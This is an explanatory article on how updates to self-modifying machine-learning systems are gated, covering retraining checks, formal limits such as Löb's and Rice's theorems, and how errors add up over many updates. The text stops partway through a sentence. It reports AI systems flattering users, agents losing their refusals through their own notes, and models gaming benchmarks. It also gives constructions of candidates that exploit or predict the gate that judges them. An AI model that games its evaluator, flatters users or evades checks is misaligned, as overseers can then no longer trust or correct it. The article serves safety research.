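# Formal safety checks and sandboxed retraining as gates on self-modifying machine-learning systems

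## What a gate on a changing model does

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from data. A training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it (also called weights), until its outputs fit a set of examples. Owners retrain many models on newer data after release, and some recent systems edit their own instructions, tools or code. A gate is a procedure that accepts or rejects each such change before it goes live. If the gate rejects the changed version (the candidate), the version in use (the incumbent) stays. Engineers usually prepare a candidate in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose processes can affect live systems only through controlled exits.

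Gates range from a script that compares two accuracy figures to a mathematical proof about a network's outputs. Some can guarantee more about a candidate model than others, but each guarantee depends on conditions that may stop holding once the model is in use.

### One update, from proposal to rollback

*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that uses what a nurse records when a child arrives at Perth Children's Hospital in Western Australia to estimate the probability that the child will need a bed. The sum of a day's probabilities is a forecast of the beds needed. The researchers replayed five years of records, from July 2019 to June 2024, as though the model had been running live, and compared different retraining intervals. Without retraining, the forecast was off by an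 average of 2.73 beds a day in 2019 and 10.6 in 2024, in a hospital that admitted about 38 children a day. With monthly retraining, the error averaged 2.73 beds a day over the whole five years. With weekly retraining it averaged 2.57, which was not significantly better.

The study compared retraining schedules, not rules for accepting a retrained model, but a gate could be added to a schedule. Suppose the hospital retrains on the first of each month. The training job runs in a sandbox on a copy of the records, takes about five minutes on the researchers' hardware, and produces a new set of parameters. The gate then tests the new model and the current one on recent arrivals that neither was trained on. Software for this step already exists. TensorFlow's *The Evaluator TFX Pipeline Component* documents a part of Google's machine-learning toolkit that scores both models on the same data and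 marks the new one as "blessed" if it meets criteria the developers have set.

What a gate catches depends on its criterion. AUROC, a common score for such models, is the probability that a randomly chosen child who was later admitted had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen child who went home; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The never-retrained model's AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.799 while its bed error nearly quadrupled, so a gate that compared only AUROC would have missed most of the damage.

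Once a change is accepted, operators release it, often to a fraction of users first, then monitor it and roll back to an earlier version if it proves faulty. The hospital can compute the error because it soon learns which children it admitted. Elsewhere the correct answer becomes known late or never, and *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, identifies this lack of ground truth as the limit on monitoring during operation. For hospital laboratories, *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends warning and stop thresholds, and for every update a version record, a responsible approver, an audit trail and a rollback plan. It also treats retraining as an option once someone has found the root cause of a problem, which is hard to reconcile with retraining on a fixed schedule. As a compromise for future work, Williams and colleagues suggest retraining whenever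 the bed error crosses a threshold, and at least monthly.

A gate can still accept a candidate that is unsafe or worse than the current model, an error called a false acceptance. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the automated tests and a small user trial generally looked good. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead. It completed the rollout on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and on Monday began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. OpenAI's early diagnosis was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but had combined badly.

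### What changes, and who proposes the change

Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, a survey from September 2026, split an update into three operations that everyday talk runs together. Let $S_t$ be the state of the system at round $t$ and $X_t$ the experience it has gathered. In simplified notation, one round is

$$C_t = \mathrm{Propose}(S_t, X_t), \quad c_t = \mathrm{Choose}(C_t), \quad S_{t+1} = \mathrm{Commit}(S_t, c_t).$$

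An updater generates a set of candidate changes $C_t$, an evaluator guides the choice of one, $c_t$, and a third operation commits that change to the system. The formula does not require the new state to be better or safer than the old one.

Selecting among proposals can increase harm even when the proposals themselves get no worse. Gong and colleagues give the example of two equally likely proposals, one of which leads to harmful actions 10% of the time and the other 30%. Picking at random gives an average of 20%. If the evaluator rewards finished tasks and the riskier proposal finishes more of them, the system always selects that proposal and the average rises to 30%. After selecting a change, the system still has to decide whether to commit it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), another survey, describes a scheme in which the system may commit, revise, ignore or quarantine the selected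 change, because success on one task is evidence that the change is useful but not permission to reuse it more widely.

In the Perth example only the parameters change, but many other parts of a system built around a language model can change too. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints in spring 2026 about the company's coding assistant to three changes. None of them touched the model's parameters, so a gate applied only when the model is retrained would not have checked them. Anthropic had lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons, shipped a caching change with a bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning, and added a line to the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's request) to keep answers short. The caching bug got past human and automated code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests. The prompt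 line caused no regression in several weeks of internal testing, and the company found a 3% drop on one evaluation only when it later ran a broader set.

Memory can change an agent's behavior even when its parameters stay the same. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents (language models that act through tools over many steps) that improve themselves as they work. They had an agent built on the coding model Qwen3-Coder-480B solve software-repair tasks for three rounds and write down the strategies it found. Before this, the agent refused 99.4% of a set of harmful coding requests. With access to its notes and no change to its parameters, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the same study, agents that wrote tools and later reused them produced tools with potential vulnerabilities in more than 76%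 of cases, and agents that fetched tools from the internet failed to reject malicious ones nearly 93% of the time.

The update procedure can also change. A coding agent that learns an unsafe repair carries it into later tasks. If the agent instead changes the rule for which skills it may keep, and the new rule skips the security check, many later changes go through unexamined. Tests that suited the old update procedure also may not cover the changes the new one produces.

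The source of a proposed change also matters. Engineers proposed the changes at OpenAI and Anthropic, and could be asked why. In the hospital example, the calendar triggers proposals without any judgement, but people still decide which records go into training. When the system proposes its own changes, as Shao's agents did, nobody curates the material it learns from, and its proposals can come to satisfy the gate's tests without serving their purpose.

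Gong and colleagues recommend four controls. *Modification boundaries* define what a system may change and who may widen that scope. For example, a coding agent may propose new skills but may not edit the security tests. *Pre-commit gating* keeps a candidate apart from the live system until an assessment is complete. *Independent verification and authorization* separates the power to approve changes from the power to propose them. A change to the evaluator or the updater needs an approver that the change cannot alter or replace. *Lineage traceability and recovery* links each accepted update to its source, its evidence and any later versions built on it, because deleting a bad skill leaves the skills derived from it in place. Under these controls, gating only supplies evidence, and a separate authority gives permission. In a fully automatic pipeline, passing the test is enough for a change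 to be accepted. These principles come from a literature review, and Gong and colleagues say that their effectiveness depends on the threat model and on having enforceable boundaries.

### When a gate is right

A gate checks a candidate model against a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. The hospital could write several specifications, and a candidate can satisfy one and fail another. One might require that the candidate's average bed error over the past ninety days be no larger than the incumbent's. Another might require that raising a child's triage urgency, with everything else on the record unchanged, never lower the estimated chance of admission.

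A gate is sound if it never accepts a candidate that violates the specification, and complete if it never rejects a candidate that meets it. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, write this down for the case where the specification is improvement. Let $V(p,q)=1$ mean that the gate approves replacing version $p$ with version $q$, and let $J$ be the true quality of a version, which may be impossible to compute. For all $p$ and $q$,

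$$\text{sound: } V(p,q)=1 \Rightarrow J(q)>J(p), \qquad \text{complete: } J(q)>J(p) \Rightarrow V(p,q)=1.$$

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) applies the same idea of soundness to safety instead of improvement, so a gate is sound if everything it accepts is safe. The two definitions differ because a safe candidate may be no better than the current model.

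Soundness and completeness are each of little use alone, because a gate can be sound by rejecting every change or complete by accepting every change. For that reason, *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* also requires a gate to keep accepting improvements over an endless run. At Perth, rejecting every change would have meant keeping the never-retrained model, which was off by 10.6 beds a day by 2024. Keeping the existing model can be the worse choice when the patients are changing, even though it seems cautious.

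### Proofs, bounds and passed tests

Three quite different kinds of evidence can stand behind an acceptance.

A proof covers every input in a stated set. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) gives the usual form. For a network $f$, a set of inputs $\mathcal{X}$ and a property $\psi$ of the output, the verifier must establish

$$\forall x \in \mathcal{X}: \; \psi(f(x)).$$

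The verifier searches for a counterexample, an input in $\mathcal{X}$ whose output breaks $\psi$. If it can show that none exists, the property holds across the whole set, including inputs nobody has thought of. The hospital's rule about triage urgency can be formally checked this way, but other requirements are hard to express formally. For example, the Perth model can also use the nurse's free-text notes, and no one has a formula for "a note that describes the same child in other words". *Science of Safe AI* lists this weakness of formal verification, together with the difficulty of scaling it to large systems. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) put the guarantee at 100% "given specified assumptions", and judged that the methods of the time could not give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced systems.

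A statistical bound holds with a stated probability for a stated distribution of inputs. Suppose the hospital draws 300 past cases at random and the candidate handles all of them acceptably. If its true failure rate were 1% or more, it would pass all 300 less than 5% of the time, because $0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$. The hospital can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. It cannot predict which cases will fail or rule out failures, and the calculation assumes that the cases are independent and come from the same distribution as future patients.

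A passed test suite supports a weaker conclusion than either. If a doctor chooses the 300 cases because they seem instructive, they are often better at finding faults than a random draw, but passing them all gives no bound on the failure rate. It shows only that the candidate handles those 300 inputs. Most gates on language models rely on this kind of evidence, and the April 2025 update to GPT-4o had plenty of it before release.

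A certificate is a proof or a statistical bound stated with its assumptions, so passing a test suite does not by itself provide one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) draws finer distinctions on a scale from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1, standardised tests at level 2 and formal proofs near the top. Level 10 also requires that people can read and check the proof. In the paper's framework, even a formal proof holds only relative to a world model, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings that may itself be wrong.

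Each guarantee also has an operating domain, the set of inputs or situations it covers. Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which someone checked a system and the data it receives in use. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a companion study at another Western Australian hospital, distinguishes covariate drift, in which the patients change, from concept drift, in which the same record comes to mean a different chance of admission. The children's hospital had both. From January 2022, around the state's largest wave of COVID-19, a classifier could tell new arrivals from those of 2018–19 with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. A bound computed on the older patients would have had little relevance to the newer ones.

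### Why an old approval does not cover a new version

Updating a model undermines its approval, as shift does when the model stays the same. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, write an update as $\theta' = \theta + u$, where $\theta$ is the old parameters and $u$ is the change. A certificate for $\theta$ implies nothing about $\theta'$ unless someone has proved in advance that a whole region of parameters is acceptable. Without that proof, safety-critical uses call for a complete re-evaluation, which is often impractical because it costs too much, takes too long or needs data that are no longer available.

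Even a seemingly harmless update may disrupt old behaviour through catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task alters parameters that an old task relied on, and performance on the old task collapses. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues illustrate this with a toy classifier that learns pairs of classes one after another and, under ordinary training, forgets the earlier pairs as it learns the later ones.

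Forgetting is usually milder in large language models than the older literature would suggest, but average scores can hide it. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly both before and after an update may have started failing a tenth of the questions while learning to answer a different tenth. A gate that compares only average scores would miss this. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore counted individual questions that went from right to wrong, correcting for lucky guesses. Across almost 30 combinations of model and training method, they found mostly low to moderate forgetting, with spikes in questions on culture and general knowledge after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. Larger models tended to forget less.

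Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but this safeguard can weaken when customers fine-tune the models, as they often do, by training them further on a smaller set of their own examples. For *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), Cao, Lyu and colleagues made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using only harmless data, and gave each version the same 288 harmful requests. The share of requests complied with rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% before fine-tuning. Its versions complied with 34% to 59% after brief, lightweight training on general instruction-following examples, and with 53.5% to 84.4% when the researchers trained all of its parameters.

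The kind of data made a large difference. In the lightweight runs on the seven main models, general instruction data weakened refusals in 54 of 63 cases, while school mathematics problems weakened them in only one model, OLMo-2-13B, and medical exam questions in none. But *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety losses in two models after ordinary fine-tuning on the same mathematics set, including Llama-3.1-8B, which had kept its refusals under Cao's training. Differences in training recipe or scoring may explain the disagreement. Until the cause is known, approving an update because its data is narrow and technical is a poor substitute for testing the updated model.

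The fine-tuned models still represented harmful requests differently from harmless ones, so the loss is also not forgetting in the ordinary sense. Cao and colleagues fitted a simple classifier, called a probe, to each original model's internal activity to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probe still separated the two almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including those that complied with most harmful requests. The separation shrank only at the point just before the answer begins, to a median of 38% of its original size in versions where refusals had weakened, compared with 87% where they had held. A gate that checked only whether the model still represents a request as harmful would therefore have passed all of these versions.

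The gate also has to test each new candidate produced by repeating an approved training recipe, because results can vary between runs. Cao's team ran each combination of model and dataset three times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the arbitrary choices in training. Harmful compliance differed between the three runs by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. In 4 of 40 combinations, some runs crossed the ten-point line and others didn't.

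## What no automatic gate can decide

If each new version needs its own check, the ideal gate would be a program that correctly accepts or rejects any candidate. Results in mathematical logic from 1931 onwards show that no such program can exist for software in general, and researchers have since worked out what this implies for systems that rewrite themselves. Faster computers and larger test suites cannot remove this limit. But the theorems apply only under certain conditions, which many real gates do not meet.

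### The Gödel machine

One of the strictest gates ever designed is part of the system it checks. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a program that may rewrite any of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. The program starts with an ordinary problem-solving method, a proof searcher, and a set of axioms, the statements its proofs may assume. The axioms describe the hardware, the environment, the program's initial code, and a utility function, typically the total reward the program can expect over its remaining lifetime.

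The searcher generates pairs, each containing a possible rewrite and an attempted proof, until it proves a statement of this form:

$$u(\text{rewrite now}) > u(\text{keep the present code}).$$

The machine then carries out the rewrite, which may also replace the proof searcher. Keeping the present code means continuing to search, so the right-hand side already counts every better rewrite the searcher might find later. A proof therefore shows that making this rewrite is better than waiting for another. Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal, provided that no contradiction follows from the axioms.

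Some of these proofs ought to be easy. If a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes almost no time to install, the machine can prove it worthwhile without calculating the exact utility of installing it or of keeping the old code. But Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms that a program can list, and that is strong enough for arithmetic, leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine cannot adopt an improvement if its value is unprovable or would take too long to prove.

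People do a good deal without proof, contrary to Schmidhuber's reply that humans, too, cannot do much when no proof of a rewrite's value exists. Monthly retraining helped at Perth Children's Hospital, although nobody could have proved in 2019 that it would, because the outcome depended on patients who had not yet arrived. A Gödel machine could include axioms about future patients, but its proof would be only as good as those axioms.

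Today's self-editing systems have mostly dropped the proof requirement. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, 2026) describes recent coding agents that edit their own codebases and build further on the versions with higher benchmark scores. The Statistical Gödel Machine, another descendant of the Gödel machine, replaces the proof with a statistical test.

### Why a system cannot vouch for its successor

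Schmidhuber also argued that a proof in favour of one rewrite automatically covers the later rewrites that follow from it. To prove this, the machine has to reason about a successor that will itself act on proofs. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a difficulty with this kind of reasoning, known as the Löbian obstacle after the logician Martin Löb. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced their paper, introduces "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, so that the pattern repeats.

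Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent that has a safe default action and a clever but untrusted component that suggests alternatives. The agent takes a suggestion only if it comes with a proof, in some formal theory $T$, that the suggested action is at least as good as the default. An outsider who believes that whatever $T$ proves is true can see that this design is safe, because every action the agent takes is either the default or provably no worse.

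Now let the agent consider building a successor of the same design, which will act on proofs in a theory $T'$. To approve it, the agent has to repeat the outsider's argument inside $T$. It therefore needs $T$ to prove, for every statement $\varphi$,

$$\Box_{T'}\,\varphi \rightarrow \varphi,$$

which reads "if $T'$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true". Suppose the successor keeps the same theory, so that $T' = T$, and let $\varphi$ be the false statement $0=1$. The formula then amounts to "$T$ does not prove $0=1$", so $T$ would be proving its own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a theory of this strength can do so only if it is inconsistent, and an inconsistent theory proves everything.

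Löb's theorem of 1955 gives a sharper limit. If $T$ proves "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$" for some $\varphi$, then $T$ also proves $\varphi$. The agent can therefore trust its own theory only about statements that the theory already proves, which doesn't help with proofs the successor has yet to find. An agent that adopted the rule "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$" for every $\varphi$ could prove that any action beats the default, even a terrible one. An agent that works in standard set theory without the rule stays consistent, but it cannot use this argument to approve even an obviously safe successor.

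Trusting a successor too much also causes trouble outside formal logic. In what Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox, an agent wants a button pressed and does not mind when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice a moment later. It reasons that waiting is fine because its later self will either press the button or have a sound argument that the button will still get pressed. Every later self reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses it. A remedy for the Löbian obstacle that restores trust in successors can bring the paradox back.

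The simplest remedy is to let each version use a slightly weaker theory than the one before. A theory $T_7$ can include the axiom that whatever $T_6$ proves is true, $T_6$ can include the same axiom about $T_5$, and so on. The agent can then justify seven rewrites before it runs out of theories. Fallenstein found an endless sequence in which each theory proves that whatever the next one proves is true, but only for statements that some checkable condition holds at every time step. Many safety requirements have this form, including Fallenstein and Soares's example, "up to time $\ell$, the AI does not destroy the world".

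Other proposals require less trust. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the second agent think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. *Working through a small tiling result* replaces the demand for one proof that covers all future proofs with a guarantee that each new successor will have its own safety proof when it arrives. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) models agents that do not always know whether they know something, in a logic where Löb's theorem does not follow. This removes the contradiction, but an agent would still need a positive reason to approve a particular successor.

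Agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs may avoid the obstacle. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with this observation and sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time. But Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier probabilistic system was subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as the proof-based ones.

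They also conclude that the Gödel machine itself faces the obstacle. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent. A reader can accept this, but the machine cannot prove it. The machine therefore cannot rule out that its present code will one day derive a contradiction, use it to "prove" that an arbitrary action is allowed, and take an action that happens to be the best one. This makes it hard to prove that a rewrite is strictly better than keeping the present code. The difficulty defeats the natural argument for a rewrite, but not every possible argument. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the new program earns the maximum reward by pressing a lever forever, and the machine can approve it without relying on any later proof.

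The obstacle applies to systems that choose their actions by proof and must endorse successors that do the same. An outside gate whose axioms are stronger than the candidate's can provide the endorsement that the candidate cannot. The problem does not arise for a model like the one at Perth, because it outputs probabilities and does not construct proofs.

### A candidate that runs the gate on itself

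A second limit applies even when the gate is outside the system. Moser and colleagues proved that no automatic gate can be both sound and complete for improvement across all programs. In their deliberately simple measure of quality, $J(p)=1$ if program $p$, given the input 0, eventually stops and outputs 1, and $J(p)=0$ otherwise.

Suppose that someone has built a gate $V$ that always reaches a verdict and is both sound and complete. Let the incumbent $p$ be a program that stops and outputs 0, so that $J(p)=0$. Now write a candidate $q$ that, on the input 0, first runs the gate on the proposal to replace $p$ with $q$ itself, and then does the opposite of what the verdict calls for:

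$$\varphi_q(0) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } V(p,q)=1 \text{ (the gate accepts)},\\ 1 & \text{if } V(p,q)=0 \text{ (the gate rejects)}. \end{cases}$$

Here $\varphi_q(0)$ is the output of $q$ on the input 0. The program $q$ has to pass its own text to the gate, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that this is possible. Programs that print their own source code are a simple example.

If the gate accepts $q$, then $q$ outputs 0 and is no better than $p$, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects $q$, then $q$ outputs 1 and is a real improvement, so the gate is not complete. A gate that always reaches a verdict must do one or the other, so it cannot be both sound and complete.

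The simple score keeps the proof short, but the argument works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, as long as one program can score higher than another. The candidate imitates the lower-scoring program if the gate accepts the candidate, and the higher-scoring program if the gate rejects it.

Henry Rice proved in the early 1950s that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have the property or none do. "Never outputs a patient's name" is a behavioural property, whereas "has fewer than a hundred lines" concerns the program's text and is easy for a computer to check. Once the incumbent is fixed, "is better than the incumbent" is also a behavioural property of the candidate, and Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their first theorem is then close to a restatement of Rice's. But their proof also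 supplies a concrete candidate that defeats the gate, and they see this candidate as the formal counterpart of a system that learns to exploit its evaluator.

Their second theorem goes further by covering a task that looks easier. A searcher receives a list of proposals and must return one improvement if the list contains any, but it does not have to judge every proposal. It may even read the code that generates the list. Moser and colleagues build a generator whose first proposal outputs 0 if the searcher picks it and 1 if the searcher does not. All its other proposals are copies of the incumbent. If the searcher picks the first proposal, that proposal outputs 0 and is not an improvement. If it picks a copy, that is not an improvement either. If it returns nothing, the first proposal outputs 1 and is an improvement that the searcher missed.

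Real gates often involve chance, secrecy or memory, and none of these restores the guarantee. Suppose a gate flips coins and gives the wrong verdict on each pair with probability at most one third. A deterministic program could run the gate on every possible sequence of flips, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept when that probability is at least one half. This program would be a sound and complete gate, which the first theorem rules out. If a gate remembers earlier proposals, for each state of its memory there is still a candidate on which it fails.

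Keeping the gate's code secret makes the bad candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists. Secrecy also becomes less effective over time, since a proposer can learn to predict the gate's decisions from its past verdicts and any accompanying comments. Adding more agents to the pipeline does not help either, because a single program can simulate all of them.

Moser and colleagues provide a version of their main theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The Lean version covers the gate theorem, the search theorem and the positive result for bounded tests, but not the results on coin-flipping gates and repeated updates. The computer can check whether the theorems follow from their definitions, but not how well those definitions fit a particular system.

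### Time limits, and what they hide

In practice, tests have time limits. Moser and colleagues show that the guarantees hold again if the gate limits how long each candidate may run, how many proposals it considers and how long it waits for each proposal, because it can then test them all. With a limit of one minute and fifty proposals, testing the incumbent and every proposal on one task takes at most 51 minutes, plus the time to generate the proposals. The search always ends, returns a proposal only if it scores higher than the incumbent, and always returns one if any of the fifty does.

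The self-defeating candidate fails here because it would have to run the whole search inside its own one-minute test to do the opposite of the verdict. It runs out of time and scores 0. The limits can vary, for example by giving larger programs more time, as long as the gate can calculate each limit in advance.

These guarantees cover only the score within the time limit. That score can improve while the quality the owner cares about gets worse, and the losses can add up. For example, an owner might test a coding agent on twenty tasks with a limit of ten minutes each. At first the agent solves ten within the limit and the other ten in about half an hour each. Each update then makes it fast enough on one of the slow tasks but unable to solve another, so the score rises by one while the number of tasks it can solve at all falls by one.

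| Updates accepted | Solved within the limit (the gate's score) | Solved late | Not solved | Solved in all (true quality) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 11 | 8 | 1 | 19 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 13 | 4 | 3 | 17 |
| 4 | 14 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 5 | 15 |

A gate that compares scores within the limit accepts all five updates, as its criterion requires, because the score rises from 10 to 15. Over the same updates, the number of tasks the agent can solve falls from 20 to 15. Comparing each candidate with the original agent instead of the latest version would not help, because the original has the lowest score within the limit.

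The table adds ten easy tasks to a chain that Moser and colleagues construct for any even number of tasks, $2k$. In their version, the score within the limit rises from 0 to $k$ while the true score falls from $2k$ to $k$. No candidate in the chain contains a reference to itself or an attempt to deceive the gate, so blocking self-reference does not stop this kind of drift.

Whether the drift matters depends on why the limit is there. If users would abandon any task that takes more than ten minutes, solutions found after that had no value and the agent has improved. If the owner chose ten minutes only to limit the resources spent on testing, the agent has become worse. Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the short limit for routine rounds and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one. In the example, allowing an hour per task would reveal the loss, and the owner could roll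 back to the original agent. It is an open question how fast quality can drift when the proposer adapts to the timing of these longer checks.

### How far the theorems reach

The theorems show that no gate can be both sound and complete, but a gate that is only sound can still be useful. One such design accepts a candidate only if a fixed, trusted checker verifies an accompanying proof that the candidate is better. The Gödel machine is the classic example. The drawback is that the gate misses infinitely many real improvements.

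A computer can work through all possible proofs and so list every pair of programs that the checker would approve. But under the simple score above, no computer can list every pair in which the candidate really is better, because some incumbents score 0 by running for ever and no general method can confirm that a program will never stop. The checker must therefore miss infinitely many of these pairs, since if it missed only finitely many, someone could complete its list by adding them by hand. The theorem does not show how many of the missed improvements an engineer would have wanted.

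The theorem also gives no failure rate. It guarantees that each gate has at least one candidate that defeats it, but that candidate may be nothing like the updates that a training job produces. The self-defeating construction needs candidates that can run the gate, or at least predict its verdict. An ordinary classifier performs a fixed amount of arithmetic on each input and cannot run its own acceptance test. For the Perth model, the theorem is therefore a much smaller concern than a change in the patients. It is more relevant to a coding agent that can run programs, read earlier verdicts and take them into account when writing its next update. Even there, Moser and colleagues note, generating candidates with no information about the gate blocks the construction, though few self-improving systems could work under such a strict rule.

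Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, draws a much broader conclusion from the same mathematics. He applies Rice's theorem to the property of staying safe through a self-modification. No algorithm can decide, for every self-modifying program, whether a safety property that holds now will still hold after the next change. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped evolving can have a safety certificate that persists automatically.

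The theorem shows that no single algorithm can settle every case, so it does not support the conclusion if that is read as a claim about each individual system. Some changing systems can still be proved safe. Suppose an agent may rewrite its planning code but cannot alter a separate filter that blocks all commands to delete patient records. A proof about the filter remains valid after each update, as long as the boundary around the filter holds. Gumbau Mezquita fairly regards such shields as a sacrifice of generality, but for many uses an owner would gladly make that sacrifice.

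He also disputes a proposal by Melo and colleagues (2025) to escape undecidability by building AI only from machines that are certain to halt. Real computers are finite, and he accepts that a checker can in principle settle any question about one fixed finite system, though this may take impossibly long. But he objects that self-modification keeps producing new systems, and that by Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950 no procedure can certify every property that holds across all finite systems. However, a gate does not need to cover all finite systems in advance. It can check each candidate when it arrives, and is then limited by the amount of computation the check requires.

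A gate that relies on a person's decision also falls outside the theorems, because they apply only to procedures that a computer can carry out entirely. Human reviewers can still be wrong, as were the people who decided to release the April 2025 version of GPT-4o even though some expert testers had correctly thought it felt slightly off. An owner can also avoid the computability limits by accepting a low error rate on the candidates likely to turn up, instead of requiring the right verdict on every conceivable one. But small errors accumulate over a long run of updates, and *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* derives another limit from this accumulation.

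## How errors add up over many updates

A gate that wrongly accepts one unsafe candidate in a hundred may be good enough for a single update, but the risk grows with every further one. If the gate accepts each unsafe candidate with probability $\delta$ and its errors are independent, the probability that it accepts at least one of $N$ unsafe candidates is

$$1-(1-\delta)^N.$$

| False-acceptance rate $\delta$ | 10 candidates | 100 candidates | 1,000 candidates | 10,000 candidates |
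|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

In every row, the risk reaches about 63% when the number of candidates equals $1/\delta$. The table covers the case where every candidate is unsafe. If only one in ten is unsafe, the risk is roughly the figure in the next row down.

More frequent updates give a gate more chances to make an error. Suppose that 1% of all updates at the Perth hospital ended in a false acceptance. Over five years, monthly retraining would mean 60 updates and a 45% chance of at least one false acceptance. Weekly retraining would mean 260 updates and a 93% chance, and the improvement in its forecast was not significant.

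Errors are often not independent. A gate with no test for flattery will pass one flattering model after another. $N\delta$ is still an upper limit on the risk, but only while $\delta$ stays the same, and a proposer that learns from test results can raise $\delta$. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) gives an extreme case: a statistical analysis program that always passes the stored benchmark because it copies a trusted method's answers on every stored test case, but announces a discovery in any other data.

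In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) simulated how errors accumulate, using a program that solves 36 numerical problems. In each of 40 rounds, they proposed a random change to one of the program's settings, and the weakest gate accepted the change if the new setting did better on a sample of eight problems. In 76.5% of 2,000 runs, this gate accepted at least one change that made the program worse or made no difference.

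### Small losses that each update is allowed

Quality can also decline when the gate applies its own criterion correctly every time. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials. If each new drug only has to be almost as good as the last one approved, the standard can drop a little with each approval.

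A simulated gate tested a diagnostic model on sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update could lose up to five percentage points on one measure if it gained on the other. Each proposed update lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the measure that fell alternated from one update to the next. Every update met the rule, but after two of them both measures were down by 1.25 points. When the gate compared each candidate only with the latest approved model, it eventually approved a model that was significantly worse than the original on both measures.

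Requiring each candidate to be acceptable compared with every earlier approved version kept bio-creep under control. This does not fix a gate that measures the wrong quantity, such as the time-limited score in the example based on Moser and colleagues.

### Why a stricter gate runs out of approvals

Wu and colleagues point out that eventual failure is not certain, even with an error rate above zero at every update, if the rate falls fast enough. If the rate at update $n$ is $0.01/n^2$, the rates add up to about 0.016 over an endless run, so the chance of ever accepting an unsafe candidate is at most about 1.6%. A rate of $0.01/n$ also falls towards zero, but its sum grows without limit, so a false acceptance is eventually certain if all the candidates are unsafe and the errors are independent.

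A stricter gate also rejects more good candidates. Feng and colleagues note that a policy with one fixed error allowance for all time gradually loses its ability to approve anything, so they count only the errors in a recent window.

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, which Arsenios Scrivens published in March 2026, asks when a gate can keep its total error finite and still go on approving changes. Let $\mathrm{TPR}_n$, the true positive rate, be the probability that the gate accepts a safe candidate at update $n$. The paper requires both

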